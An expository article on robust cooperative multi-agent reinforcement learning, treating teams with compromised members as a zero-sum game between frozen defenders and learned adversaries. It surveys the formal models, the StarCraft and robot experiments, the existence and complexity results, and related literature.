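# Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning as a zero-sum game between fixed defenders and adaptive adversaries

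## Cooperative teams of learning agents and how they fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and in the cooperative kind they also share one reward. Researchers train such teams to steer robot swarms, set traffic lights and keep voltage steady in power grids.

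Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning studies what happens to a team when some of its members stop behaving as they learned to, because their hardware has failed or an attacker has taken them over, and how to train teams that lose less when this happens. Much of this work treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Engineers train a team and fix its policies. An adversary then takes over some members and learns the behaviour that does the most damage to that particular team. The members that still run their trained policies are the defenders. The payoff is the team's reward, which the defenders try to raise and the adversary tries to lower, so a single number describes the outcome for both sides.

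### States, policies and returns

At each time step the environment is in some *state*, a description of everything that affects what happens next. In a robot arena, the state is the position, heading and speed of every robot. The agent chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and yields a *reward*, a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In most current work the policy is a neural network, whose numerical weights are its *parameters*. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the agent's reward.

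The *discounted return* adds up the rewards of an episode and gives less weight to later ones:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little more than a third as much as the same reward now. Since chance affects both the environment and some policies, designers compare policies by their *value*, the expected discounted return from a given starting point.

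An agent rarely has access to the whole state. At each step it receives an *observation*, and the sequence of its past observations and actions is its *history*. Policies usually act on histories because a single observation can leave out too much. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) compared agents with and without memory in battles from the computer game StarCraft II. Agents without memory did well in an easy battle, but memory was crucial in a harder one, where three units had to learn to alternate between retreating and shooting. A defender can also use its history to detect a compromised teammate, since any sign of the compromise has to appear there.

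### One reward, many partial views

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by its parts:

- a set of agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a set of states, with a probability distribution over the starting state;
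- a transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ when the team takes the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$;
- one reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each observation;
- a horizon (the number of steps), a discount factor, or both.

The reward depends on the joint action, so one member can drag down the score of all. Each agent acts on its own history $h_i$ alone, and the team's joint policy is therefore a product:

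$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

Two agents can coordinate only as far as training has fitted their policies to each other and their histories carry related information.

The problem is very hard because each agent sees only part of the environment. Amato counts roughly $|A|^{|O|^{H}}$ deterministic policies over $H$ steps for an agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations. With two actions, two observations and five steps, one agent has about 4.3 billion policies, and a team of two has the square of that number. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, which in practice means doubly exponential time in the worst case. Learning algorithms instead search for good policies without proving that they are the best.

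A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action after the same history, while a *randomised* (or stochastic) policy draws its action from a probability distribution. A fully cooperative team never needs to randomise, because some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. If the teammates' policies are fixed, an agent's randomised policy earns a weighted average of what various deterministic policies would earn, so at least one of those earns at least as much. Repeating this replacement for each agent in turn produces a deterministic joint policy that does at least as well as the original.

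The argument fails once an adversary can learn the team's habits and exploit them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, point out that a zero-sum game does not always have an equilibrium in deterministic policies, and conclude that the best policies for a team under threat are randomised.

### Training together, acting apart

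Most cooperative teams learn by *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Amato calls this the most common arrangement, and the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes it as the dominant coordination model in research and applications. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state and the other agents' observations, policies and parameters. After training, each agent can use only its own history. Amato says nobody has formally defined the idea, and he counts any information that is unavailable at execution as centralised.

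Two algorithms of this type appear often in the robustness literature. MADDPG trains each agent's policy using a *critic*, a second network that estimates value from the whole team's information and is used only during training. QMIX learns a separate value function for each agent and combines them into one for the team, so that each agent can later choose actions using its own value function.

In ordinary training every teammate works for the common reward, so the learned policies are fitted to partners who cooperate, and to the particular partners present in training. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) attributes agents' excessive reliance on one another to this. A correlation between a teammate's movements and the right response can hold throughout training and stop holding as soon as the teammate fails.

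### Two test tasks

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, built by Samvelyan and colleagues, consists of small battles in which a separate agent controls each allied unit and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. Each agent observes units within a radius of nine, including their distance, relative position and health, and the last actions of teammates in that range. It cannot tell whether a teammate it doesn't observe is outside this radius or dead. It can move in one of four directions, attack a chosen enemy within a radius of six, stop, or, if dead, do nothing.

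The shared reward depends on the damage done to enemies, with bonuses for kills and victory. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) gives the bonuses as 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. Good teams learn to *focus fire*, shooting enemies one after another instead of spreading the damage. They also learn *kiting*, drawing an enemy into a chase while staying far enough away to take little or no damage.

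In the StarCraft map 4m vs 3m, four allied marines face three enemy marines. The map is not among the original 14 battles, in which the allies never outnumber an enemy army of the same unit type. In one of those battles, five marines face six, and the best algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tested stopped improving before they could win it consistently. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* explains that the StarCraft tasks became unsolvable when an adversary controlled one unit, so the experimenters gave the team additional units. If the adversary takes one of the four marines in 4m vs 3m, three defenders remain against three enemies.

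In the *rendezvous* task, ten agents start at random places in an arena and have to gather. The same paper trains them in simulation, then copies their policies, including the adversary's, directly onto ten e-puck2 robots, which are small wheeled teaching robots, in a two-by-two-metre indoor arena. Real robots collide, slip and misread their sensors, so the task also tests whether behaviour learned in simulation still works on physical robots.

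### One marine walks away

In their Bayesian-game paper, Li and colleagues froze teams trained on 4m vs 3m and trained an adversary to control one marine. Against a team trained with MADDPG, the adversary hardly needed to fight. It walked its marine down the map, which drew two of the three defenders out of the battle and left the last one to face three enemies alone.

The team has lost much more than one marine's firepower here. The defenders can win with three marines against three, since the method that Li and colleagues propose comes close to the maximum reward under the same kind of attack. The damage comes from how the defenders respond to the marine that the attacker controls. Each marine observes its teammates' positions and last actions, so the attacker also controls part of the input to the other marines' policies. The benchmark makes distraction even more harmful. In the ordinary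 game, an idle unit under attack shoots back automatically, but Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the allied side, so a marine under fire does not shoot back unless its policy orders an attack.

Training against adversaries does not reliably fix the problem. One comparison team in the same experiments had trained against adversaries and learned some kiting. When the compromised marine advanced, two defenders at half health fell back, as they might if a healthy teammate were stepping up to shield them. This left a third defender, already badly hurt, exposed to enemy fire, and it died at once.

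The rendezvous robots fail differently. In simulation, MADDPG agents learned to form a tight group and then wait for stragglers. A compromised robot never arrives, so the others keep waiting.

These are single episodes chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how often each pattern occurs. The average rewards are better evidence of how much harm the attacks do, because Li and colleagues trained each team from five random seeds and attacked every member in turn, which makes 20 attacks per method on this map.

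*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks with 13 kinds of disturbance. Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated better were also more robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness also did not carry over from one kind of disturbance to another. For example, a team that withstood noise in every agent's actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy.

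The harshest action disturbances in that study mixed a hostile policy into one agent's behaviour with a weight of 0.2, or into every agent's with a weight of 0.1, whereas the adversary in 4m vs 3m controls its marine completely. The study therefore does not measure a full takeover, but its trend gives little reason to expect that ordinary tuning for cooperation would protect a team against one.

### From robust control to frozen teams

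Designing against an opponent is an older idea than learning agents. In robust control, particularly in $H_\infty$ methods, engineers treat errors in their model of a machine as external disturbances and design the controller to cope with the worst of them. In 2005 operations researchers applied a similar idea to sequential decision problems with *robust Markov decision processes*, in which the decision-maker maximises its return against the worst case in a set of possible environments.

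*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains a second learner, the adversary, to produce disturbances. For example, the protagonist might be a simulated two-legged walker and the adversary might push on its feet. If the protagonist's reward at a step is $r$, the adversary's is $-r$. The protagonist learns for some iterations while the adversary's parameters stay fixed, then the adversary learns while the protagonist's stay fixed, and the cycle repeats. The paper argues that the adversary must keep learning because the protagonist could overfit to a fixed adversary's pushes. The pushes also need a force limit, since a strong enough adversary can always knock the walker over.

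Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different starting parameters. On four of five tasks, training with an adversary produced a higher average reward than the same learning algorithm without one, even when nothing disturbed the machine during the test. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was easy for both methods. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call the approach a dominant paradigm but list serious weaknesses. An unrestrained adversary keeps driving the protagonist into states from which it cannot recover and can learn little. Earlier work they cite also found instability even in simple linear systems.

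Two papers in 2019 brought the idea closer to the problem of compromised teammates. Shihui Li and colleagues extended it to teams with M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG in which each agent trains as if all the others might shift their actions slightly in the most harmful direction. Adam Gleave and colleagues studied *adversarial policies*, which lower a particular victim's return merely by acting in the same environment.

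The 2023 paper on mutual information regularisation combines these strands in a zero-sum game between "defenders with fixed parameters during deployment" and adversaries who control an unknown share of the team. The Bayesian-game paper of the same year also assumes that the defenders' policy stays fixed during the attack and must withstand the worst adversary. In Pinto and colleagues' game, the two players take turns learning throughout training, whereas in the mutual information game the defenders finish learning before the final adversary starts and get no direct information about which teammates it controls.

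## The game between defenders and adversaries

The Dec-POMDP cannot represent a team member that works against the team. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* extends it to an *action-adversarial Dec-POMDP* by adding a set of *threat scenarios* $\Phi=\{0,1\}^N$. Each scenario $\phi$ assigns each of the $N$ agents a 0 if it follows its trained policy or a 1 if the adversary chooses its actions. In the StarCraft map 4m vs 3m, $\phi=(0,0,1,0)$ means that the adversary controls the team's third marine. When every entry is 0, the model reduces to the ordinary Dec-POMDP.

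### Whose policy produces the action

Under attack, every agent still has its own history and takes its own action. The scenario determines only whose policy produces that action, and the joint policy becomes

$$\hat\pi(\hat{\mathbf a}_t\mid\mathbf h_t,\phi)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\left[\phi^i\,\pi^i_\alpha(\hat a^i_t\mid h^i_t,\phi)+(1-\phi^i)\,\pi^i(\hat a^i_t\mid h^i_t)\right]$$

Since $\phi^i$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms in each bracket drops out, and agent $i$ follows either its trained policy $\pi^i$ or the adversarial policy $\pi^i_\alpha$. The environment's transitions and rewards still depend on the joint action in the usual way, so the adversary can do harm only through actions the compromised agent could already take. A compromised marine can walk away or stand idle, but it cannot extend its range. It also cannot shoot its teammates, because the action set only lets a marine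 attack enemies.

In the formula, the scenario $\phi$ is an input to the adversarial policy but not to the defenders' policies. The adversary therefore knows which members it controls, while each defender has to use one policy for every scenario and can adapt only through what it observes. Each compromised member acts only on its own history. Two captured robots at opposite ends of an arena can carry out a plan they learned together, but they cannot pool what they currently see.

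### The two objectives

Let $V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\phi)$ be the team's expected discounted return from state $s$ in scenario $\phi$, when the defenders use $\pi$ and the adversary uses $\pi_\alpha$. The adversary takes the frozen $\pi$ as given and looks for

$$\pi_\alpha^*\in\arg\min_{\pi_\alpha}V_{\pi,\pi_\alpha}(s,\phi)$$

Such a policy always exists when $\pi$ is fixed. The value it leaves the team is the team's worst-case return in that scenario, $\underline V_\pi(s,\phi)$. The defenders' objective has two terms:

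$$\max_\pi\;\Big\{V_\pi(s)+\mathbb E_{\phi\neq\mathbf 0}\big[\,\underline V_\pi(s,\phi)\,\big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the team's normal return, with no agent compromised. The second term is the average, over all the other scenarios, of the lowest team return the adversary can cause in each.

Giving the two terms equal weight assumes that the team is attacked in half of its episodes. Half the sum is the team's expected return at that attack rate, and halving a sum does not change which policy maximises it. An operator who expects an attack in one episode out of a hundred would use weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and might get a different policy. In their Bayesian-game paper, Li and colleagues use a general prior over scenarios, which lets the designer choose these weights.

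### Why the added term leaves the game zero-sum

The two sides' payoffs no longer cancel once the defenders' payoff includes the normal return $V_\pi(s)$, which is usually not zero. If $W(\pi,\pi_\alpha)$ is the team's average value over the scenarios with an attack, the defenders receive $V_\pi(s)+W$ and the adversary receives $-W$, so the payoffs add up to $V_\pi(s)$.

The adversary cannot influence this surplus, because $V_\pi(s)$ is the return of a team without compromised members. Subtracting it from the adversary's payoff gives $-V_\pi(s)-W$, the negative of the defenders' payoff. For any given team, the subtraction lowers the payoff of every adversarial policy by the same amount, so their order does not change. For example, if a team's return is 10 without an attack, and two adversarial policies reduce it to 3 and 7, the adversary's payoffs are −3 and −7 before the subtraction and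 −13 and −17 after it. The first policy is the better attack in both cases. The defenders' payoff does not change. Both sides therefore have the same best responses as in a zero-sum game, so the original game is strategically equivalent to one.

The normal return still matters to the defenders, who may accept a somewhat lower worst-case return to improve it. The equivalence would fail if the extra term depended on the adversary's choices. For example, an attacker penalized for being noticed would sometimes do less damage to stay hidden, and its gain would no longer equal the team's loss.

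The paper on mutual information regularisation puts the minimum inside the average over scenarios in the defenders' objective, but outside it in a later formula. The two forms are equal because the adversary knows the scenario and can learn a separate policy for each one, so it minimises the average by minimising the value in each scenario.

### Ten robots, 1,023 scenarios

A team of $N$ agents with $k$ compromised members has

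$$\binom{N}{k}=\frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

possible scenarios. For the ten robots in the rendezvous task, this gives 10 scenarios with one compromised robot, 45 with two and 120 with three. Over all sizes from one to ten, the total is $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$. A team of twenty has more than a million.

The defenders' objective averages over these scenarios but doesn't specify their probabilities. If all 1,023 counted equally, only 55, about 5%, would have one or two compromised robots. In 638, or 62%, the adversary would control at least half the team, so designers who optimised this average would mostly be preparing the robots for large-scale compromise. The set also includes the scenario in which the adversary controls all ten robots, but this doesn't affect the choice of policy because no defenders remain and every trained team gets the same return.

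The experiments in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* focus on attacks with few adversaries. For attacks with one adversary, the experimenters compromised each agent in turn and averaged the results. For attacks with two, they sampled five scenarios at random. On the StarCraft map 5m vs 3m, the team's five marines form ten possible pairs. The reported robustness is therefore an equally weighted average over small attacks and does not measure the full objective.

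Capping the number of compromised agents reduces the number of scenarios defenders must train for. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* considers an attacker who can corrupt up to $k$ of $n$ agents, which for ten agents and $k=2$ leaves 55 scenarios. In the Bayesian-game paper, Li and colleagues assume one vulnerable agent per episode, which would leave ten. The count matters because training episodes are divided among the scenarios. If a run of 100,000 episodes drew evenly from all 1,023 scenarios possible without a cap, each would come up about 98 times. The mutual information paper argues that adversaries trained on so little experience stay weak, and that defenders trained only against weak adversaries remain vulnerable to a strong one.

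### Averaging, taking the worst, or distrusting everyone

Designers also have to decide how to combine the scenarios into one score. Take a team of three agents and the three scenarios in which the adversary holds exactly one of them. Suppose two candidate policies have these worst-case returns:

| | Agent 1 compromised | Agent 2 compromised | Agent 3 compromised | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
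| Policy A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A designer who compares average results picks A, while one who compares worst-case results picks B. If the scenarios are not equally likely, A still has the higher average as long as the third scenario accounts for less than four ninths of the attacks.

Averaging suits random failures. If motors burn out regardless of a robot's role, policy A loses everything in one breakdown out of three and does very well in the other two. An intelligent attacker who had studied policy A would take agent 3 every time. The Bayesian-game paper is not entirely consistent on this point, because its threat model lets the attacker select the compromised agent, but its objective averages over a prior, as if the selection were random. If the attacker can choose, the average overstates the team's return unless all scenarios are equally bad.

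Many evaluations report averages. In a 2025 empirical study, Li and colleagues define robustness as expected return over a distribution of disturbances, but for changes to the environment they report the worst of 50 sampled cases.

The worst-scenario rule needs a cap on how many agents the adversary can compromise. An adversary that compromises an extra agent can always let that agent keep running its trained policy, so adding agents to a compromised group never raises the team's worst-case return. Without a cap, the worst scenario is therefore always the one with no defenders left, where all policies score the same and the rule cannot rank them. With a cap of two among ten robots, it is enough to examine the 45 possible pairs.

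Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, fix the number of adversaries at $K$ and train for the worst choice of targets. Their algorithm, RoM-Q, learns a function $Q(s,\mathbf a)$ that estimates the return after the team takes joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$. At each update it goes through every group $c$ of $K$ agents, finds the best randomised policy for the remaining agents, written $-c$, by linear programming, and keeps the lowest value:

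$$V(s)=\min_{c}\;\max_{\pi_{-c}}\;\min_{a_c}\sum_{a_{-c}}\pi_{-c}(a_{-c}\mid s)\,Q(s,a_c,a_{-c})$$

In RoM-Q, the maximum comes after the choice of $c$, so the algorithm computes the defenders' best policy as if they knew which agents were compromised. Suppose one policy returns 9 in the first of two scenarios and 0 in the second, and another policy does the reverse. Defenders who know the scenario get 9 in both. Defenders who must commit to one policy without knowing the scenario can guarantee only 0, and choosing between the policies by coin toss raises their guaranteed expected return only to 4.5. The value that RoM-Q computes can therefore be too optimistic for a team that does not know which agents are compromised.

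Nisioti and colleagues tested RoM-Q on a simulated network of two nodes that execute tasks or pass them to each other, with a heavy penalty when a node overflows. RoM-Q earned the highest reward against every attack they tried. However, there are only two scenarios to check with two nodes and one adversary, and they acknowledge that checking every group requires a lot of computation in general.

A third approach, used in M3DDPG and the later ROMAX, avoids the enumeration by training each agent as if all the others were hostile. In a team of ten, agent 1 prepares for the scenario $(0,1,1,\dots,1)$ and agent 2 for $(1,0,1,\dots,1)$, so no single scenario describes what the whole team is preparing for. This approach would use none of the six returns in the table, because every scenario there has only one hostile agent. Both 2023 papers criticise it as too pessimistic, since an attacker is unlikely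 to control all the other agents. The small shifts that M3DDPG allows reduce the pessimism but model a full takeover poorly. The papers' criticism follows from the definitions, but it is not disinterested, because both propose competing methods.

### What the threat model assumes

The Bayesian-game paper sets out the assumptions most fully. A single attacker chooses the compromised members at the start of an episode, keeps the same ones until the episode ends, and can make them take any action available to them. Training is centralised as usual, but after deployment each defender has only its own partial observations and is not told which members are compromised.

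The defenders' problem is easier in one respect when the compromised group stays the same, because evidence about a teammate remains relevant until the episode ends. Nisioti and colleagues drop this assumption. Their adversaries arrive at a random time and can pick new targets in each state. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of $N+2$ players in which a "Switcher" decides which agent fails and when, and an "Adversary" controls how the faulty agent behaves. The Switcher can delay a failure until it would hurt the team most, such as when one particular robot is holding a formation together.

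The harshest assumption about actions is that the attacker controls them completely. A weaker attacker might override an agent's choice only some of the time, or alter it only by a limited amount, like the adversary with limited force in Pinto and colleagues' walker experiments. Li and colleagues regard intermittent attacks and attacks on several agents as straightforward extensions of their model.

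The zero-sum form assumes that the attacker cares only about the team's loss. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) instead treat the attacker's objective as uncertain.

### Corrupted observations, messages, rewards and dynamics

A team can also fail when every agent follows its trained policy. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, give each agent its own adversary, which falsifies the state the agent perceives. The false state must lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one, and the adversary receives the negative of its agent's reward. The environment still evolves from the true state. In their example, two agents move across a plane towards separate goals. One perceives the other at a slightly wrong position and chooses a straight path that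 looks clear, and the two collide.

Nisioti and colleagues note that manipulating an agent's observations can do no more harm than manipulating its actions directly. A false observation can only induce an action that a direct attacker could have chosen. This comparison holds only when both attackers target the same agents. A small error in all ten robots' perception might do more harm than the complete loss of one robot.

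Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that in their model of state corruption, neither an optimal policy nor a robust Nash equilibrium, from which no player gains by deviating alone, is guaranteed to exist. They also prove that a policy maximising the worst-case expected value exists. He and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists in their own model under certain conditions.

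When teammates exchange messages, an attacker can corrupt the messages while leaving the actions alone. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) studies compromised agents that keep acting as they were trained to, which makes them harder to detect. The attacker learns the adversarial message that most reduces the team's return, and blends it with or adds it to the agent's normal message. The defence is a filter that tries to identify and repair altered messages. The payoffs in the formal game are exactly opposed, but the attacker's training objective also penalises large changes to a message. If that penalty were part of the attacker's real payoff, it would break the equivalence described above.

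Errors in the reward affect a frozen team only through training, when it may have learned the wrong behaviour from inaccurate rewards. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, represent uncertainty about rewards and transitions by an imaginary player called "nature", which picks the worst possibility for each agent from a given set. Their motivation was autonomous car racing, where policies trained in simulation often did badly on the track. Their agents may have different rewards, and Zhang and colleagues point out that adding an adversary to such a game makes it general-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs need not sum to zero, and much harder to solve. The defenders in the action-adversarial Dec-POMDP avoid this problem because they share one reward, so an adversary that lowers it opposes all of them equally.

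The environment's dynamics can also differ from the training model. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, consider a set of possible environments around the one used in training and optimise the team's return in the worst of them. All agents prepare for the environment that is worst for the team. Qu and colleagues show that if each agent prepares for its own worst environment instead, the agents' precautions can be incompatible, because the environment that is worst for one agent may not be worst for the team. If the real environment lies within the assumed set, the computed value is a lower bound on the true one. In their tests on building climate control and StarCraft, teams trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions than teams trained without this precaution.

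These categories overlap mathematically. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers attackers that corrupt observations and actions together. It proves that for any given attackers, there is an ordinary Dec-POMDP with altered dynamics in which every joint policy has the same value as it has under attack. The defenders can therefore treat a compromised teammate with a fixed policy as part of the environment.

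Protection against altered dynamics does not necessarily protect a team against the takeover of a member. Methods for uncertain dynamics usually allow for small departures from the training model, whereas a takeover can drastically change what happens next, though only in ways that the captured member's actions could cause. A set of environments wide enough to include every takeover would probably also include many changes that no adversary could cause, and a team trained against all of them would be more cautious than necessary.

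## What it means for the defenders to be fixed

A team with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour, because a policy that acts on histories can respond to what it observes. Many policies with memory are recurrent networks, which summarise the history in a vector called the hidden state. The hidden state changes at every step while the weights stay the same. A StarCraft marine with frozen parameters can therefore stop following a teammate that has walked away from the battle, if it learned that reaction in training.

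Fixed defenders cannot learn a reaction that training left out. If an adversary can defeat them by walking away, that tactic will work equally well in later episodes, because each episode starts with an empty history.

Defenders with a frozen rule can still adapt a great deal. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks without changing their parameters, by using their record of past observations and actions. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), that record may extend beyond the current episode. Defenders with such a record could react to attacks from earlier episodes, and an attacker would have to treat the whole recorded period as one long episode.

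Gleave and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that it is realistic to assume a fixed victim, because developers commonly deploy trained models with static weights. They give autonomous vehicles as an example.

### The defenders as part of the environment

Suppose two robots earn 10 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise, and the fixed defender takes the left door with probability 0.8. The team earns 8 on average if the captured robot goes left and 2 if it goes right. The captured robot can treat the defender's choice as a random event with fixed probabilities, without considering the defender's objective.

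The same averaging works over many steps. Let $a_i$ be the action of the compromised agent and $a_{-i}$ the actions of the defenders. If every agent saw the state and acted on it alone, the adversary would face the transition probabilities

$$T_\alpha(s,a_i,s')=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,T\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i}),s'\big)$$

The attacker's reward would be the negative of the team's reward, averaged in the same way. Because the defenders are fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single agent acts in an environment whose state it can see. *Adversarial Policies* uses this reduction for two-player games. The attacker does not need to know the defenders' policy, because an ordinary learning algorithm can find a good attack by trial and error.

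Real defenders act on histories, so the state $s$ alone does not determine how they will behave. Two battles can reach the same positions and health, but only in one of them have the defenders just watched a marine desert. The adversary's problem therefore needs an extended state $e=(s,h_{-i})$ that includes the defenders' histories. After the defenders act and receive new observations $o'_{-i}$, their histories grow to $h'_{-i}$. The probability of reaching $e'=(s',h'_{-i})$ is

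$$P(e'\mid e,a_i)=\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid h_{-i})\;T(s,\mathbf a,s')\;O(o'_{-i}\mid \mathbf a,s')$$

where $O$ is the probability of the defenders' observations. With $\pi$ frozen, these probabilities depend only on $e$ and $a_i$, so $e$ contains everything that affects the future. The compromised agent sees only its own observations, which makes its problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the single-agent counterpart of the Dec-POMDP. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) describes the same construction for ordinary teams, where one member improves its policy while the others keep theirs.

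In their Bayesian-game paper, Li and colleagues write the adversary's transitions in terms of $s$ alone, although their defenders act on histories. Extending the state to include the histories fixes this detail, but the number of histories grows exponentially with time. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021) avoids this growth by giving each agent a controller with a finite number of memory settings, so the extended state records the current settings instead of whole histories. Three defenders with ten settings each multiply the number of states by 1,000. The hidden state of a recurrent network also takes finitely many values on a digital computer, but far too many to list.

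An adversary with several members faces a Dec-POMDP, since the captured agents act on separate histories and share one reward, the negative of the team's. The engineers faced the same kind of problem when they trained the team, so the attacker can use the same algorithms. If the captured agents could pool their observations during the episode, one controller could direct them all and the problem would reduce to a POMDP. A cooperative team never needs to randomise, so the worst attack can be deterministic even when the defenders randomise.

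### Why a worst adversary exists

Li and colleagues prove that a most harmful adversary exists against any fixed defenders. This is trivial if the adversary controls nobody. Otherwise the adversary faces a POMDP or a Dec-POMDP, and they cite earlier work to show that optimal policies exist in both. For Dec-POMDPs, they cite *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, whose model runs for a finite number of steps without discounting. The Bayesian-game model runs forever with discounting, so the existence of an optimal policy there needs a further argument.

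If the number of steps is limited and the sets of agents, states, actions and observations are finite, there are finitely many deterministic attacks. At least one of them must leave the team with the lowest return, so a worst attack exists.

If the game never ends, there are infinitely many attacks, and an infinite list of returns need not have a lowest entry. For example, the list 1, ½, ⅓ and so on approaches 0 without reaching it. Discounting ensures that a lowest return exists, because two attacks that agree for a long time leave the team almost the same return. At $\gamma=0.99$, all rewards after the first 1,000 steps together add at most 0.0043 times the largest single reward. Some sequence of deterministic attacks pushes the return ever closer to its lower limit. There are only finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many attacks in the sequence share one of them.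 Infinitely many of those also act the same way at the second step, and so on. These shared choices define a single attack. For any number of steps, it agrees with attacks whose returns are as close to the limit as one likes, so with discounting its own return equals the limit.

Without discounting, the conclusion can fail even in a small finite problem. Suppose a captured robot can strike one of two teammates, once, and only one of them matters to the team. Each step of watching gives the robot a noisy clue about which one it is. Waiting another step always improves its odds of choosing correctly, but waiting forever does no damage, so no attack does the most damage. With discounting, later damage counts for less, so at some point the robot does best to strike.

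Continuous actions can cause a similar failure. Suppose a captured robot does more damage the closer it drives to a teammate, but contact triggers an emergency stop that prevents all damage. No attack does the most damage, because the robot can always drive slightly closer without touching its teammate. Existence proofs for continuous problems therefore need further conditions. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) uses continuous costs and a form of compactness, a property that stops a sequence of policies from approaching a limit outside the permitted set. *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (2017) calls proving existence "a quite challenging problem" in team decision theory.

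The lack of a minimum matters little for the defenders' objective. If returns are bounded below, an attacker can push them arbitrarily close to their greatest lower bound, and designers can use that bound in place of the minimum.

### How hard the worst adversary is to find

Bernstein and colleagues ask how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected return, assuming there are fewer steps than states. They cite earlier results for single agents and prove the result for teams. These results apply to the adversary as follows.

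| Members the adversary controls | Its problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One, which sees the whole extended state | MDP | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One, which sees only its own observations | POMDP | PSPACE-complete: solvable with polynomial memory, but known methods take exponential time in the worst case |
| Two or more, with separate observations | Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete: no polynomial-time method exists |

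The problem's size here includes the extended states, so it grows with the defenders' memory. In general, finding the worst attack by two captured agents is at least as hard as solving a two-agent Dec-POMDP, because negating the reward of any such Dec-POMDP and adding a defender whose actions have no effect turns it into an attack problem.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports a 1999 result by Madani and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP that runs forever, whether some policy reaches a given discounted return. So in games that never end, a worst adversary always exists under the Bayesian-game model, but no program can always determine whether that adversary can push the team's return down to a given level. A search algorithm can still approximate the worst return to any desired accuracy by ignoring late rewards,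 but the computation required rises steeply with the number of steps it keeps.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many attacks are easy to find, as the deserting marine shows. Practical methods give up the guarantee of finding the worst one. JESP, which *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* describes, improves one agent's policy at a time until no agent can improve alone. An attacker who uses it can therefore miss the worst attack. If two captured robots can block a doorway only together, the method may never move either of them. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) limits what agents can remember, which keeps computing time polynomial in the size of the problem, including the size of that memory. The worst attack may need more memory than this allows. A team's worst-case return may therefore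 be much lower than its return against the attacks a search has found.

### Switching between frozen policies

An operator could also store several frozen policies and switch between them. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, study this defence for a single agent whose attacker falsifies the states the agent perceives. The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode. Afterwards it uses the total reward to raise the probability of policies that have done well, while the networks' weights stay fixed.

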